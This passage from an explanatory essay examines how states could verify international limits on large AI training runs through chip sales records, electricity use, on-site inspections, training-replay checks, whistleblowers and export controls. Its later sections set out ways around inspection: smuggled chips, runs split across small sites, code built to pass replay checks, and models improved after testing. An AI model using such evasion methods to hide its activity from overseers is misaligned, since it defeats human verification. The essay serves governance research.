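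Inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and with electricity use. If a state declared 20 MW of AI computing at a site that was drawing 45 MW, the difference could power nearly 18,000 more chips. Because it could also power something harmless, the discrepancy would be grounds for a visit but not proof of a violation. Sales records have gaps too. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before. Their central estimate was 140,000, enough for four simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each.

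The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit a suspected site 12 hours after giving notice, and the state cannot refuse, according to Wasil and colleagues' study of older agreements. That is too little time to move 32,000 chips, but enough to delete the records of what they had been doing. Inspections would therefore be much more useful if an AI agreement also required chips to keep their own secure logs. Inspectors could also visit chip factories to check that new chips kept these logs.

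Confirming the computation is the hardest step. In one method, the developer would save copies of a model at regular points during training. Inspectors would then pick a few of the intervals between those points at random, repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they got the same result. If 10% of the intervals were misreported, checking 20 would give an 88% chance of finding at least one of them.

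But computers can give slightly different results when they repeat the same AI calculation, and someone trying to cheat could design data or code to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list both as problems for researchers to solve. They also propose devices that would record data as it passes between chips, but someone still has to find suitable devices or design and build them.

Even a perfect record of the training would not show whether the model was safe, so inspectors would also have to test it. The joint exercises show how much the results can depend on the test settings, which an agreement would need to specify in advance.

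Protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. A project that relied on AI agents for most of its research could need fewer people, which would weaken this check. An employee in an authoritarian state would also take a much greater risk than one in California, where SB 53 gives some protection.

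Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large AI projects in six largely independent ways: through security features in the chips, two kinds of external device, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), likewise think rivals could verify many kinds of AI agreement, but only after substantial work on the tools.

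In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### Export controls as leverage and as an obstacle

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies essential machines. The governments of these places can therefore decide who gets the chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

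The controls could be part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues point out that American restrictions cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could confirm how buyers used their chips, the United States could sell to countries it now refuses, and American companies would earn more. Inspection deters cheating only when the penalty is large enough. A country that broke the agreement would lose its supply of chips, which would be a serious penalty if it could not make its own.

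China can make some of its own chips, and American pressure has given it a reason to make more. The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "back doors", and later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that it contained any, but the concern had some basis, because American legislators had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips.

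The same suspicion would apply to verification. If a chip reported its activity to inspectors, China could not rule out that it also reported to American intelligence or let someone in the United States switch it off. Devices that both countries had examined and could attach to existing chips might be easier to accept, which is a good reason to develop them.

Export controls also give China reasons not to let anyone count its chips. Inspectors would find the smuggled ones, and the United States could use their findings to shut down the suppliers. Inspectors would also learn how many chips Chinese factories can produce and how well those chips work. The United States could offer amnesty for chips that China declared by a certain date, but that would mean accepting past violations of its own law.

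The export controls help inspectors in one way, by limiting the number of advanced chips in China. But if the controls lead China to build a separate chip industry, inspectors will learn less and less about China's chips from Taiwanese and American sales records. The United States would get more from a bargain if it offered one before that happens, though it would also give up an advantage that some American officials would rather keep.

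### Ways around inspection

Training methods that need fewer chips could make an agreement's chip limits outdated. Supporters of chip controls can reply that better algorithms would also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models would keep improving and inspectors could still monitor them. That reply holds if the danger comes from whichever model is most capable at the time, but not if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because training a model with that ability will take fewer and fewer chips.

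A state could also divide a large run among small sites. If an agreement covered only data centres with at least 1,000 chips, 33 smaller ones could together hold 32,000. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training, but engineers are reducing this problem. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on computers in five countries. That run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. Spreading out the chips would not hide the purchase of 32,000 of them, so inspectors should check total chip sales as well as large data centres.

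Companies and governments will worry that inspectors could steal a model's weights. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over a similar concern, that it might reveal commercial secrets. Inspectors can count chips or read an electricity meter without seeing the weights. To check a training run, they could use a sealed computer at the developer's site that reports only whether the result matched. But each side would have to trust that computer, and nobody has yet built one that rival states have approved.

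The most difficult objection is that models can improve after training. Better instructions alone raised Llama's score on the network's reading test by more than nine points, and tools or extra time to reason can add much more. A model that passed its tests in January might therefore fail them in June without further training. Governments could repeat the tests regularly and, as Baker and colleagues propose, monitor the large numbers of chips needed to run a model for millions of people. Neither measure would catch a small group that had improved a stolen or published model on a few machines.

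Trials could show how serious these weaknesses are. Two friendly countries could have the staff of one data centre try to hide a training run while foreign inspectors looked for it. They could repeat this with different methods and record how often the inspectors found it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts who would try to defeat the checks. Britain and Canada, for example, could start with a few hundred chips without waiting for the United States and China to agree.
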